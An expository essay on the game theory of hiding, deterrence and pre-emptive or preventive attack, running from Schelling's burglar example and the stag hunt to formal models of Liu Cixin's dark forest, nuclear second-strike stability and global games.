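# Hiding, deterring and striking first when rivals cannot be clearly observed

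## The choice between hiding, growing and striking first

Game theorists have worked since the 1950s on the problem facing two parties that can destroy each other but cannot observe each other clearly. Even if neither is hostile, each must decide how to act without knowing how strong the other is, what it intends or, in some cases, whether it exists. The problem comes up in nuclear strategy, in speculation about other civilizations and, more recently, in the rivalry over advanced AI.

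In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) used the example of a householder with a gun who hears a burglar downstairs, where the burglar has a gun too. Both would most like the burglar to simply leave. The householder has little information and five options: hide, by keeping still in the dark; grow stronger, by loading a second gun or phoning the neighbours; deter, by shouting a warning; attack, by firing at the first shadow; or wait and listen, which brings better information but may let the burglar shoot first. Choosing one option can undermine another. A householder who shouts is no longer hidden, and a burglar who hears a gun being loaded can't tell whether it is for self-defence or for killing.

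Thomas Hobbes described much the same predicament in *Leviathan* (1651), where people with no common ruler have reason to attack out of fear alone. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the paper behind the burglar chapter, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could reason themselves into an attack that neither wanted. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked what makes such fear better or worse between states. The security dilemma is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy able to do that could also raid a neighbour's coast and cut off its trade. The novelist Liu Cixin moved the idea into space in *The Dark Forest* (2008), where civilizations stay silent and destroy any other they find. Ou (2026), in *Dark Forest Theory*, rebuilt the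 novel's argument as a formal game with computer-checked proofs.

### Attacking early, deterring and hiding

In a pre-emptive attack, one side strikes because it believes the other is about to attack. The standard example is Israel's strike on Egypt in June 1967, at the start of the Six Day War. *The Notion of a “Pre-emptive War”* records that this strike is called pre-emptive in textbooks of international law and even in travel guides. A preventive attack comes earlier, because the attacker expects the other side to be stronger or more dangerous later. When Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in Iraq in 1981, no Iraqi attack was close, but Israel was running out of time to stop the threat from developing.

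The two kinds of attack go wrong for different reasons. *Striking First* (Mueller et al., 2006), a RAND Corporation study of when the United States might attack early, distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. The first is poor intelligence about the adversary's plans, which dominates when the threat looks imminent. The second is that the future is not yet settled, which matters more the further ahead the attacker is looking. Better intelligence reduces the first kind of uncertainty much more than the second.

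Outsiders can argue for a long time about whether a strike was pre-emptive or preventive, because the difference lies in what the attacker believed. Israeli and American officials described their strikes on Iran in February 2026, which killed its supreme leader, as pre-emptive. Lawyers in the Mail & Guardian's *Khamenei killing puts limits of self-defence under UN Charter to the test* (2026) objected that self-defence requires an imminent armed attack, not just dangerous capabilities. The strikes were preventive if no attack was imminent, and when the article appeared, neither government had published detailed evidence that one was.

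Deterrence means keeping another party from attacking by making it expect a loss if it does. Schelling gives the example of a driver who parks across a road. The threat is passive, and the oncoming driver decides whether to collide. It works only if that driver sees the parked car. Deterrence therefore requires some visibility, whereas concealment means hiding one's existence, location, strength or intentions. After the Osirak raid, Iraq moved its nuclear work out of easy view, and Mueller and colleagues judge that it very successfully limited its vulnerability to another raid. But a weapon can't deter rivals who don't know it exists. Some forces can combine deterrence with partial concealment. For example, a navy can make it known that it has missile submarines while keeping their locations secret.

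### Three games that look alike

Suppose each of two parties either holds back or attacks. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the payoff to the party choosing the row and the second is the other party's payoff. Larger payoffs are better.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Other holds back | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4, 4 | −2, 6 |
| Attack | 6, −2 | 0, 0 |

Here each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 6 instead of 4 if the other holds back, and 0 instead of −2 if the other attacks. Both therefore attack and get 0, when they could have had 4 each by holding back. Reassurance cannot help, because each side would attack even if it had no fear of being attacked.

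| Stag hunt | Other holds back | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4, 4 | −2, 3 |
| Attack | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

The only change is that the payoff from attacking a party that holds back drops from 6 to 3. Both sides now like mutual restraint best, and the only reason to attack is the worry that the other will. The name "stag hunt" comes from Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag together but go hungry if a companion runs off after a rabbit.

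| Chicken | Other holds back | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4, 4 | −2, 6 |
| Attack | 6, −2 | −5, −5 |

In chicken, the temptation payoff is 6 again, but mutual attack is now the worst outcome. Each side wants to attack if the other will give way, and otherwise to give way itself. Jervis notes that a sufficiently destructive war produces this game.

The first two sets of numbers come from Moehler (2009), *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*. "Assurance game" is another name for the stag hunt. Philosophers including John Rawls and David Gauthier had read Hobbes's lawless condition as a prisoner's dilemma. Moehler argues that the problem there is a lack of assurance, and also shows how a ruler can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Someone who cheats gets 6 if undetected and −2 if caught. If they believe the chance of being caught is 3 in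 8, their expected payoff from cheating falls to 5/8 × 6 − 3/8 × 2 = 3, the figure in the stag hunt.

A policy that works in one kind of conflict can be a disaster in another. When Khrushchev offered to withdraw Soviet missiles from Cuba, he also told Kennedy that the Soviet Union understood it could not attack the United States successfully. In a stag hunt that message is sensible because it removes a reason to pre-empt, but in chicken it invites the other side to push harder, since the advantage goes to whoever seems unable to back down. Jervis gives examples of misjudgement in both directions. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom they could satisfy. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told the Senate that any nation that thought the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember that the guilty flee when nobody pursues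 them. By that reasoning, a frightened Soviet Union would look the same as an aggressive one, since both would object to the treaty.

### Equilibrium and the safer bet

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own. Leaving aside equilibria in which the parties randomize, the prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, in which both sides attack. The stag hunt has two, one in which both sides show restraint and one in which both attack. Chicken also has two, and in each, one side attacks while the other gives way.

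A Bayesian equilibrium extends the idea to parties with private knowledge about themselves, such as their strength or their willingness to attack. Game theorists call this a party's type. The equilibrium specifies what each type does, and no type would do better by switching, given the probabilities it assigns to the other party's type. Suppose that in the stag hunt above one party in five attacks regardless. If the ordinary parties all hold back, each expects 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 2 = 2.8, whereas attacking would bring 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so restraint among ordinary parties is an equilibrium. If two in five attack regardless, restraint brings 1.6 and attacking brings 1.8, so restraint is no longer an equilibrium.

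When there are two equilibria, one approach is to expect the risk-dominant one. In a symmetric game like this one, that is the equilibrium whose action does better if the other side is equally likely to choose either action. In the stag hunt above, holding back would then have an expected payoff of 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, and attacking 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5. Mutual attack is therefore risk-dominant, although it gives each party 0 and mutual restraint would give each 4. Moehler calculates that, with these payoffs, a party should hold back only if it thinks the probability that the other will do so is above two thirds. If the payoff from a surprise attack were 1 instead of 3, this threshold would fall to 0.4 and mutual restraint would become risk-dominant.

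### Reading an ambiguous sign

Even odds are a convention for someone with no information, but real parties usually have some, though not enough. This situation is called partial observability. An agent cannot see the true state directly, but it receives observations that depend on that state and contain errors. From these it forms a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and revises it by Bayes' rule.

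Suppose a government gives a neighbour a one-in-ten chance of planning an attack. A satellite then photographs fuel trucks moving towards the border. Mueller and colleagues warn that conspicuous preparations of this sort may be the prelude to an attack, but also a feint or a defensive measure. Say that a neighbour planning to attack would show such trucks nine times in ten, and a neighbour with no such plan three times in ten. Bayes' rule weighs each explanation by how likely it was beforehand and how well it predicts the evidence:

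P(attack | trucks) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.36 = 0.25

The probability has more than doubled, but the odds are still three to one that nothing is wrong. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise the probability to 0.5. If the second photograph shows the same exercise a day later, it adds almost nothing, and a government that counts it as fresh evidence will overestimate the danger. An empty road would have lowered the probability to below 0.02.

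By the same calculation, if the neighbour can conceal its preparations for an attack so well that trucks appear no more often than they would during an exercise, the photograph provides no evidence and the belief stays at 0.1. Promises of peace can be uninformative for the same reason. In Ou's model, hostile and friendly civilizations can send identical messages, so a message doesn't change the belief. Estimation becomes harder when the neighbour is making its own estimates, because each side then needs beliefs about the other's beliefs. This reasoning can continue indefinitely, so designers of planning agents that model one another have to limit the number of levels.

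The better a party could survive a mistake, the more of this evidence it can wait to collect before acting. According to Jervis, Britain after the Napoleonic Wars was protected by the Channel and could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions plain. Austria had strong powers all around it and would already have been in grave danger by the time it was sure, so it had to respond to much weaker signs.

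### The strike threshold and the offence-defence balance

Ou's notation puts the decision into a few symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | Base threat: the probability that the other side attacks whatever one does |
| r | The probability that the other side attacks for any reason, fear included |
| q | Strike success: the probability that an attack destroys its target |
| K | The cost of making a strike |
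| M | The loss from destruction |

Ou's π includes both the chance that the other side is hostile now and the chance that it becomes a lethal threat before anyone could check. Including the latter assumes that a party able to destroy another will also be willing to. Ou acknowledges that this assumption is an interpretation of the novel's premises and does not follow from them.

A party that waits is destroyed with probability rq, for an expected payoff of −rqM. A party that strikes pays K, and if the strike fails, with probability 1 − q, the survivor hits back and succeeds with probability q. The expected payoff is −(1 − q)qM − K. Striking is the better choice when r is above the strike threshold:

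r* = 1 − q + K/(qM)

With q at 0.7 and K at 0.7% of M, the threshold is 0.31. The government with the satellite would wait after one sighting of trucks, when the probability is 0.25, and strike after two, when it is 0.5. With q at 0.4 and the same K, the threshold rises to about 0.62, and the government would wait in both cases. The payoffs slightly overstate the benefit of attacking, because they assume that a party that decides to strike will strike first, which cannot be true of both parties.

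Much therefore depends on q, which represents what strategists call the offence-defence balance in Ou's model. Jervis says the offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He asks two questions about the balance. The first is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of attacking forces, and the answer mostly decides whether there is an arms race. The second is whether, with existing forces, it is better to strike first or to absorb the blow, and the answer decides whether a crisis turns into a war. Ou's q measures only the second. Jervis adds that if observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, a state can arm itself without alarming its neighbours.

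Critics of the idea reply that most weapons can be used for both attack and defence, and that leaders living at the same time have disagreed about which had the advantage. Leaders have also shared the same mistake. In 1914 the continental powers believed that whoever moved first could break up the other's mobilization, and each knew that the other believed it. Their leaders' estimate of q, which was much too high, pushed the armies towards each other, but trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. At sea the same governments knew what mines, submarines and coastal guns could do, and Jervis points out that each navy began the war by preparing to defend itself.

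## Attacking out of fear of being attacked

A party can use the strike threshold to decide what to do once it has estimated the danger it faces. But part of that danger comes from the other side's fear, which depends on what the other side expects the first party to do. In the ninth chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling asked whether these fears could reinforce each other until a small temptation to shoot first became a near certainty of shooting. In his example, neither the householder nor the burglar wants a fight, but the burglar may think that the householder wants to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar wants to. Each further layer seems to give both another reason to fire.

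The same structure occurs among people on the same side. Two business partners can each run off with the joint assets, and each suspects that the other has thought of doing so. When the police close in on a gang, some members may consider killing others to stop them from informing, which gives those others a good reason to inform.

### Schelling's model

Schelling first tried giving every layer of suspicion its own probability. Let P₁ be the chance that the burglar really prefers to shoot, P₂ the chance that the burglar thinks the householder really prefers to, P₃ the chance that the burglar thinks the householder thinks the burglar does, and so on. The overall probability that the burglar shoots is then:

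1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)…

If every term were 0.1, ten terms would give 0.65 and thirty would give 0.96. Schelling gave up on this formula because it has no rule for generating the later terms. The householder has to guess each one separately for the particular situation, so the series stops when time or patience runs out.

The next attempt made each party's expectations depend on the other's choice. Each party gets 1 if nobody attacks, h if it surprises the other, −h if the other surprises it, and 0 if both attack at once. Schelling set h at 0.5, so that peace is better than even a successful surprise attack. Each party also has some probability P of attacking when it should not, through irrationality, by accident or because it secretly prefers to. Both parties know both probabilities.

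Suppose the other party intends to hold back but will attack anyway with probability P. The two options are worth:

- holding back: (1 − P) − Ph
- attacking: (1 − P)h = h − Ph

The Ph terms cancel, so holding back is better than attacking when P is below 1 − h, which is 0.5 here. At P = 0.2, holding back is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4. At P = 0.8, holding back is worth −0.2 and attacking 0.1.

Fears of fears either leave the probability of attack unchanged or raise it to one. If both values of P are below the limit, each party can see that the other has no reason to shoot in self-defence, so second-order and third-order fears do not arise. If one value is above the limit, the party facing that risk attacks in self-defence, the other foresees this and attacks too, and the later layers of fear make no difference.

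Schelling got the same answer from a version in which the parties take turns, with each turn representing one step of "he thinks I think". Risk does accumulate in this version, since a 10% chance of irrational attack at each turn gives a chance of more than 50% over seven turns. But if the party with the first turn can calculate this, it attacks at once.

All of this requires both values of P to be visible to both sides. Schelling assumed this to avoid an endless series of guesses about guesses. He argued that the assumption did not beg the question, because the visible risks alone don't determine whether anyone will attack. Real rivals rarely know these values, and are even less likely to know that the other side knows them.

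### Nerves and false alarms

Fear can build up gradually if people respond to it without calculating. A householder frightened by a burglar becomes more likely to fire without deciding to. The burglar sees the gun shaking and gets frightened too, which puts the householder in more danger. Schelling noted that a committee can behave like this even if every member is rational. If members would vote for an attack at different levels of danger, and attendance varies, a majority for attack becomes more likely as the danger grows.

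A military warning system can miss a real attack, or it can mistake a seagull for a bomber. On a fixed budget, a government can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. If it thinks the danger has grown, it will set the system to react to weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. The other government has to take that risk into account, so it sets its own system to react to weaker evidence too.

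Suppose, for illustration, that each side's probability of attacking is 0.05 plus half of the other side's. Starting from 0.05, the probabilities rise to 0.075, then 0.0875, and settle at 0.1, twice the original figure. If each side adds nine tenths of the other's probability, they settle at 0.5. If each adds the other's full probability, they keep climbing until attack is certain. Schelling's condition for a stable outcome is that the fractions the two sides add, multiplied together, come to less than one.

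Both governments would be safer if they agreed to make their warning systems less sensitive. Schelling found that when two sides have equal underlying risks and identical equipment, and a successful surprise attack is worth no more to them than peace, their best bargain is to have no warning systems at all. But such a bargain is hard to police because much of a system's sensitivity depends on how commanders will interpret future evidence, which inspectors cannot see.

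Schelling therefore looked for changes that both sides could observe. A richer country might pay to improve its rival's alert system, much as a distrustful business partner might buy the other a second padlock for the vault. A side can even gain by losing its own ability to surprise the other. Suppose the burglar's P is 0.6. Holding back is worth 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 to the householder, and attacking is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The householder therefore attacks, the burglar expects it, and both end up with 0. If the floorboards creak so loudly that surprise is impossible, attacking is worth nothing to the householder, who holds back, and both do better.

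### The novel's argument, premise by premise

Liu Cixin's novel starts from a similar fear and reaches a much stronger conclusion. Liu (2015), in *The Dark Forest, Prologue*, has the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie give two axioms to Luo Ji, a sociology lecturer, along with two further concepts that she doesn't explain. Whitman Cobb (2021), in *Sophons, Wallfacers, Swordholders, and the Cosmic Safety Notice*, describes how Luo Ji later completes the argument. It runs roughly as follows:

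1. Survival is the primary need of civilization.
2. Civilizations keep growing, but the total amount of matter in the universe is constant.
3. Even if two civilizations each believe the other to be benevolent, neither can know what the other thinks about its own thoughts. The novel calls this a chain of suspicion. Distance prevents them from settling the matter by talking.
4. A civilization can make a sudden technological leap, so a weak neighbour may not stay weak. The novel calls this a technological explosion.
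5. A civilization that finds another therefore cannot tell what it intends, and leaving it alone risks giving away one's own position. The safe course is to destroy it at once and to stay hidden from everyone else.

In *Dark Forest Theory*, Ou proves that the two axioms do not imply the conclusion, giving four cases in which both axioms hold and peace is still possible. Retellings often present the conclusion as following from the axioms.

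In the first case, the two civilizations can verify each other's intentions. Each then knows that the other will not strike, so waiting is better than striking.

In the second, a powerful third party punishes attackers. A civilization that waits dies with probability at most q. One that strikes already runs a risk of q(1 − q) from return fire if its strike fails. If the enforcer adds a risk of q², the attacker's total risk is q − q² + q² = q. Striking is then at least as dangerous as waiting, and it also uses up resources. At q = 0.7, q² is 0.49, so the enforcer would need to destroy about half of all offenders.

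In the third, defence is so strong that strikes never succeed, and a strike simply wastes its cost.

The fourth case is frequent contact. A patient civilization will refrain from striking if it expects a strike to bring strikes in every later round. Suppose that mutual restraint yields w per round, striking a restrained neighbour yields g, and mutual striking yields p. Restraint is worthwhile when a unit of payoff one round from now is worth at least (g − w)/(g − p) today. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of w = 4, g = 6 and p = 0, this threshold is one third. If a round lasts as long as a message and its reply, a civilization that discounts the future at 1% a year could keep the peace with a neighbour up to about 55 light years away. This argument requires a victim that can survive the first strike and retaliate, which the novel's weapons prevent.

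To derive the novel's conclusion, Ou adds five conditions: nobody can enforce agreements, nobody can verify intentions, messages travel no faster than light, technology can advance suddenly, and striking first is sometimes advantageous. If any one of these is dropped, some part of the conclusion can fail. The formal model doesn't use the second axiom, about finite matter. Ou suggests that scarcity plausibly increases the base threat, but doesn't prove it.

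### How much fear justifies a strike

In Ou's model, striking is better than waiting when r, the probability of being attacked for any reason, is above the strike threshold r* = 1 − q + K/(qM).

However bad extinction would be, a small enough chance of it does not justify a strike. The loss M counts against striking as well as against waiting, since a failed strike can also end in extinction, so M cancels everywhere in the formula except in the last term. As M grows, the threshold falls towards 1 − q but never goes below it. A party whose strikes succeed seven times in ten should tolerate almost a 30% chance of attack, no matter how highly it values survival.

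The table gives the expected losses as fractions of M, assuming that one party in ten attacks regardless (so the base threat π is 0.1) and that a party loses a negligible amount by striking.

| | q = 0.7 | q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Strike threshold r* | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Loss from striking | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Loss from waiting if only the hostile tenth strike (r = 0.1) | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Loss from waiting if everyone strikes (r = 1) | 0.70 | 0.40 |
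| Loss from waiting if the rest are as likely to strike as not (r = 0.55) | 0.385 | 0.22 |

In both columns, restraint among the ordinary parties is an equilibrium because, if the others wait, a party loses less by waiting than by striking. Universal striking is also an equilibrium because, if everyone else strikes, a party loses more by waiting. The columns differ in the last row. At q = 0.7, striking is the better reply to even odds that the others will strike, so it is risk-dominant. At q = 0.4, restraint is narrowly risk-dominant. The boundary is q = (1 − π)/2, or 0.45.

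A third equilibrium lies between the other two, with just enough ordinary parties striking to make the rest indifferent. That share, (r* − π)/(1 − π), is a tipping point. It is 22% at q = 0.7 and 56% at q = 0.4, so when attackers are more accurate, a much smaller group of nervous parties is enough to make striking the best policy for everyone else.

Restraint stops being an equilibrium only when π exceeds r*. If one party in ten is hostile, this requires strikes to succeed more than nine times in ten. When π is below r*, peace is possible in the model but not guaranteed, and the outcome depends on what each side expects. If each side observes q with small errors of its own, they reach the risk-dominant equilibrium.

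Philosophers who have applied such games to contact between civilizations disagree about whether each side should expect the other to attack. Dam (2026) recounts in *First Attack, Final Offensive* that Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis took a two-player Cold War game in which war is risk-dominant and applied it to first contact, where the parties cannot talk. Jebari and Asker later argued that finding one civilization nearby would suggest that there are many more and that something keeps them from attacking one another. If both parties reasoned this way, each would think an attack unlikely and neither would need to strike.

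### Whether suspicion grows to certainty

The chain of suspicion is supposed to remove that choice by driving r up to one. A civilization begins with the base threat. It then adds the chance that a non-hostile neighbour will strike out of fear, then the chance that the neighbour fears its fear, and so on. An early version of *Dark Forest Theory* set the probability of striking out of fear equal to the current estimate of the threat:

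r(n+1) = π + (1 − π)r(n)

Starting from π = 0.1, this gives 0.1, 0.19, 0.27, 0.34 and so on, passing 0.9 after 21 steps and approaching one. The solution is 1 − (1 − π)ⁿ⁺¹, which is the product that Schelling discarded with every term set equal to π. Ou corrected the argument in September 2026. Being afraid is not the same as being afraid enough to act, and the chain needs to say how many civilizations would act at each level of fear. Call that share F(r):

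r(n+1) = π + (1 − π)F(r(n))

If all non-hostile civilizations are alike, F is zero up to r* and one above it. With π = 0.1 and q = 0.7, the threshold is 0.3, so F(0.1) = 0 and the next estimate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. The chain stops at its first step, as it does at q = 0.4. At q = 0.95 the threshold is 0.05, so F(0.1) = 1 and the next estimate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1. The estimate either stays at 0.1 or jumps to 1, which is Schelling's all-or-nothing result again.

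When civilizations differ in how much fear makes them strike, the chain can stop before attack becomes certain. Suppose a fifth of the non-hostile ones will strike at any fear above 0.05, and the rest only above 0.5. The estimated chance of attack then rises from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. None of the others will strike at 0.28, so the estimate stops rising there, at almost three times its initial value but far from certainty.

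Peace that would hold among identical civilizations can also fail when their thresholds differ. If the base threat is 0.25 and every non-hostile civilization has a threshold of 0.3, none is willing to strike and the chain stops at once. If the thresholds are instead spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.4, the average is the same, but a quarter of the non-hostile civilizations are already willing to strike at 0.25. That raises the estimated threat to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.44, which is above every threshold, so the estimate reaches one at the next step.

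The original shortcut corresponds to thresholds spread evenly from zero to one. It assumes that some peaceful civilizations would attack with almost no provocation, starting a cascade that continues because there is no gap in the thresholds to stop it. The novel's premises don't imply that such civilizations exist. Making extinction worse doesn't create them either, because it only lowers each civilization's threshold towards its own 1 − q.

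In *Unravelling into war*, Schaefer and Sohn (2021) do assume a wide spread of temperaments in their reading of Hobbes. They object that Moehler's assurance game cannot explain why Hobbes thought war inevitable, since mutual cooperation is one of its equilibria. In their model, a continuum of people care to different degrees about how much they have compared with others, and nobody knows how much anyone else cares. Trust then unravels until everyone attacks, even if nobody enjoys conquest for its own sake. This supports the novel's intuition that war can spread among people with mostly modest aims, but also shows that the intuition depends on a particular variety of temperaments and ignorance about them. Whether any real set of rivals meets these conditions is an empirical question.

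### When the two strikes cross

Ou assumes that a party that decides to strike will strike first, which cannot be true of both parties when both decide to strike. At q = 0.7, each party in the model then dies with probability 0.21, for an average of 0.42 deaths in total. But one of the two has to strike first. That strike kills the other party with probability 0.7, and with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 it fails and the reply kills the attacker. The average is therefore 0.91 deaths, more than twice the model's figure.

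To repair this, let t be the probability that a strike arrives before the other side has launched its own. Against a party that is about to attack, striking lowers the chance of death from q to q − tq². Against a party that is not, striking raises it from zero to q(1 − q). With a negligible cost of striking, the threshold becomes:

r* = (1 − q)/(1 − q + tq)

| Chance t of striking in time | r* at q = 0.7 | r* at q = 0.4 |
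|---|---|---|
| 1 (Ou's assumption) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 (a coin toss decides who is first) | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| 0 (the strikes always cross) | 1 | 1 |

Two equally quick parties can't both have t above 0.5. If t is 0.5 for both, striking is still risk-dominant at q = 0.7, because even odds on what the ordinary parties do put r at 0.55. But the value of q above which striking is risk-dominant rises from 0.45 to about 0.62. For moderately reliable weapons between those values, Ou's payoffs wrongly make striking risk-dominant.

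In the bottom row, attacking first is pointless because the other side's strike is already on its way and destroying the launcher can't stop it. A party that is certain of attack does no better by striking. If striking has any downside, the party does worse, and universal striking is then no longer an equilibrium. Schelling made the same observation about gunfighters in the Old West. If both could be sure of living long enough to shoot back with unimpaired aim, neither would gain by drawing early, and neither would have much reason to fear that the other would try.

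When a strike takes longer to arrive than the other side takes to launch, the two sides' strikes can cross in flight. In an extreme case, two civilizations are 50 light years apart. A strike at the speed of light takes 50 years to arrive and can prevent only attacks that the target has not launched by then. In the novel, civilizations cannot resolve their suspicions of each other because light takes so long to travel between them, but the same delay rules out most pre-emption. A civilization could still have a preventive motive, to destroy a neighbour before it becomes dangerous in the more distant future.

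### Looking for fear in experiments and in wars

An experiment could separate fear from other motives for attacking. Two people sit at separate computers, each with a button. Pressing it costs the presser a little money and the other person much more, and it disables the other person's button. In a comparison condition, only one person has a button, so that person has nothing to fear. Someone acting out of spite would press in either condition. If people pressed much more often when both had buttons, fear would be the likely reason.

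Such a game would be close to the most favourable case for the theory. An attack always succeeds and the first press disarms the other player, so q is 1 and nobody faces retaliation. The strike threshold is then the cost of pressing divided by the loss from an attack. This number is small, so a modest suspicion should be enough to prompt a strike. The game couldn't show how people behave when strikes often fail or when the victim can retaliate.

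The historical record has no such comparison condition. The usual examples of pre-emption are the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and the Six Day War of 1967. A list of wars cannot show how dangerous fear is in a crisis. Estimating that requires knowing how many crises gave leaders a serious reason to fear attack, and how many of those crises ended with leaders holding back.

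In 1967 q was unusually high because combat aircraft parked on open runways were easy to destroy, and whichever air force struck first was likely to control the sky. In May, Egypt moved troops into Sinai, expelled the United Nations peacekeepers there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. At the end of the month it signed a defence pact with Jordan. On 5 June Israeli aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground within hours.

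Historians still dispute whether Israel's leaders believed that an Egyptian attack was imminent. Menachem Begin, a minister in the 1967 government, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troop concentrations did not prove that Nasser was about to attack, and that Israel had decided to attack him. President Johnson had told the Israeli foreign minister in late May 1967 that American intelligence did not expect an Egyptian attack. However, Egyptian commanders had prepared an air strike for 27 May, which Nasser called off. Israel also could not keep its reservists mobilized for long without crippling its economy. If Israel's leaders mainly worried that their position would get worse with time, the 1967 war, the standard example of a pre-emptive war, was at least partly preventive.

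Six years later, Israel had a clearer warning but did not strike first. On the morning of 6 October 1973, its leaders had good intelligence that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. The chief of staff asked for a pre-emptive air strike, but the prime minister, Golda Meir, refused, largely because she feared that Israel would lose American support if it fired first. In the model's terms, r was close to one, but K, which includes the political damage from a strike, was high, and the government expected to survive the first attack.

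## What weapons deter when each side sees the situation differently

In October 1973 the Israeli government could let its enemies fire first because it expected to survive the attack. Nuclear strategists built the theory of deterrence on the same condition. A side that can count on a second strike, meaning retaliation after an attack, can deter its rival without having to fire first.

### Secure and vulnerable weapons

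In the strike game, an attack that destroys its target also destroys the weapons the target would have used to reply, so q covers both. Showing the effect of a second strike requires separating the two. Let d be the probability that a first strike disarms the other side, and let q now be only the probability that a launched strike destroys the target country. A side that waits is destroyed with probability rq, where r is the chance that the other attacks. A side that strikes first is destroyed with probability (1 − d)q, because the victim replies unless the strike disarmed it. If striking carries no penalty of its own, it is better than waiting only when r is greater than 1 − d.

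When d is 0.9, an 11% chance of attack justifies a strike. Firing first gains nothing if d is zero or if the two strikes are sure to cross. The destructive power q cancels out, so whether a strike is justified depends on how well the weapons can survive.

More powerful weapons can therefore make both sides less safe. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and a warhead destroys its target silo four times in five. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires everything leaves its victim about 20 missiles and has none left. With three warheads per missile, the attacker needs only 67 missiles to aim two warheads at every silo. About four of the victim's missiles survive, and the attacker still has 33. Each country then has a reason to fire first and knows the other does too. In 1993 the United States and Russia signed the START II treaty to give up land-based missiles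 with several warheads, but it never came into force.

In the early 1950s the United States kept its nuclear bombers on a few crowded airfields. President Eisenhower reasoned that bombers could be called back after takeoff, but might never take off if they were left on the ground. The US Navy later argued that a small number of missiles on submarines would deter as well as a much larger number on land, and would give a president time to think. Schelling argued in 1958 that equal numbers of weapons would not make the two sides safe if each could wipe out the other's forces. He preferred weapons that could hit cities but not missiles, because a country would gain nothing by firing them early.

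Critics of this kind of stability object that it may encourage smaller wars. If both sides are sure that no conflict will turn nuclear, they have less reason to avoid a conventional one.

### How small errors select an equilibrium

So far, both sides know how vulnerable the weapons are, and each knows that the other knows. Schelling made a similar assumption about the risk of irrational attack, and under that assumption fears of fears made no difference. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) dropped the assumption of shared knowledge in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*. In a global game, payoffs are drawn at random from a range of possibilities, and each player sees them with its own small error. For games with two players and two actions, they proved that only the risk-dominant equilibrium survives as the errors shrink towards zero.

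The original strike game, with a single q, shows how this happens. Suppose the base threat π is 0.1, striking carries no penalty, and each side estimates q with a typical error of 0.05 and has no other information about it. A side should strike when r is above 1 − q.

A side whose estimate is above 0.9 strikes whatever it expects ordinary rivals to do, because the hostile tenth alone puts r at 0.1. A side whose estimate is 0.85 would wait if it trusted ordinary rivals to wait. But there is a 24% chance that an ordinary rival's estimate is above 0.9, in which case that rival strikes. That puts r at 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.24 = 0.32 or more, well above the 0.15 needed to justify a strike, so the side strikes too. By the same calculation, a side strikes at every estimate down to 0.81.

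Both sides can work this out, so the same argument applies with 0.81 in place of 0.9. The limit falls to 0.74, then 0.69, and so on.

A similar argument works upwards from low values of q. If q is low enough, a side waits whatever it expects its rival to do. *Dark Forest Theory* creates such cases by letting q fall below zero, and a real penalty for striking would also create them. A side with an estimate slightly above zero then expects an ordinary rival to wait, so it waits too. Repeating this reasoning raises the limit below which everyone waits from 0 to 0.09, then 0.16, then 0.21. The two limits meet at 0.45, the boundary (1 − π)/2 above which striking is risk-dominant. Smaller errors shorten each step but don't change the meeting point.

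They meet at 0.45 because a side with exactly that estimate is indifferent between striking and waiting, as a side at a cutoff must be. It cannot tell from its own estimate whether the other's is higher or lower, so it thinks an ordinary rival is as likely to strike as to wait. That puts r at 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. At q = 0.45, a strike is worthwhile only if r is above 1 − 0.45, which is also 0.55. If both sides used a cutoff of 0.6 instead, a side at 0.6 would still put r at 0.55 but would need r to exceed only 0.4 to justify a strike. It would also want to strike at somewhat lower estimates, so 0.6 could not be the cutoff.

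Suppose that q is really 0.6 and that no error exceeds 0.01. Both sides attack, even though each is certain that ordinary parties could safely hold back if they trusted each other, and certain that the other knows this. Each side's estimate could be up to 0.02 below the other's, so each further layer of "it may think that I think" can add another 0.02. After about fifteen layers, the imagined estimate reaches 0.9, where striking is best whatever ordinary rivals do. These layers of suspicion matter here only because attacking was already the safer choice. Morris and Shin (2000) note in *Global Games* that van Damme later linked this effect to Schelling's problem of surprise attack.

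### Priors, noise and public news

The calculation assumed that every value of q was equally likely beforehand. For other smooth priors, *Dark Forest Theory* proves that the cutoffs lie in a band around 0.45 that narrows as the errors shrink. The possible values of q must still include some low enough, and some high enough, that one action is best whatever the other side does.

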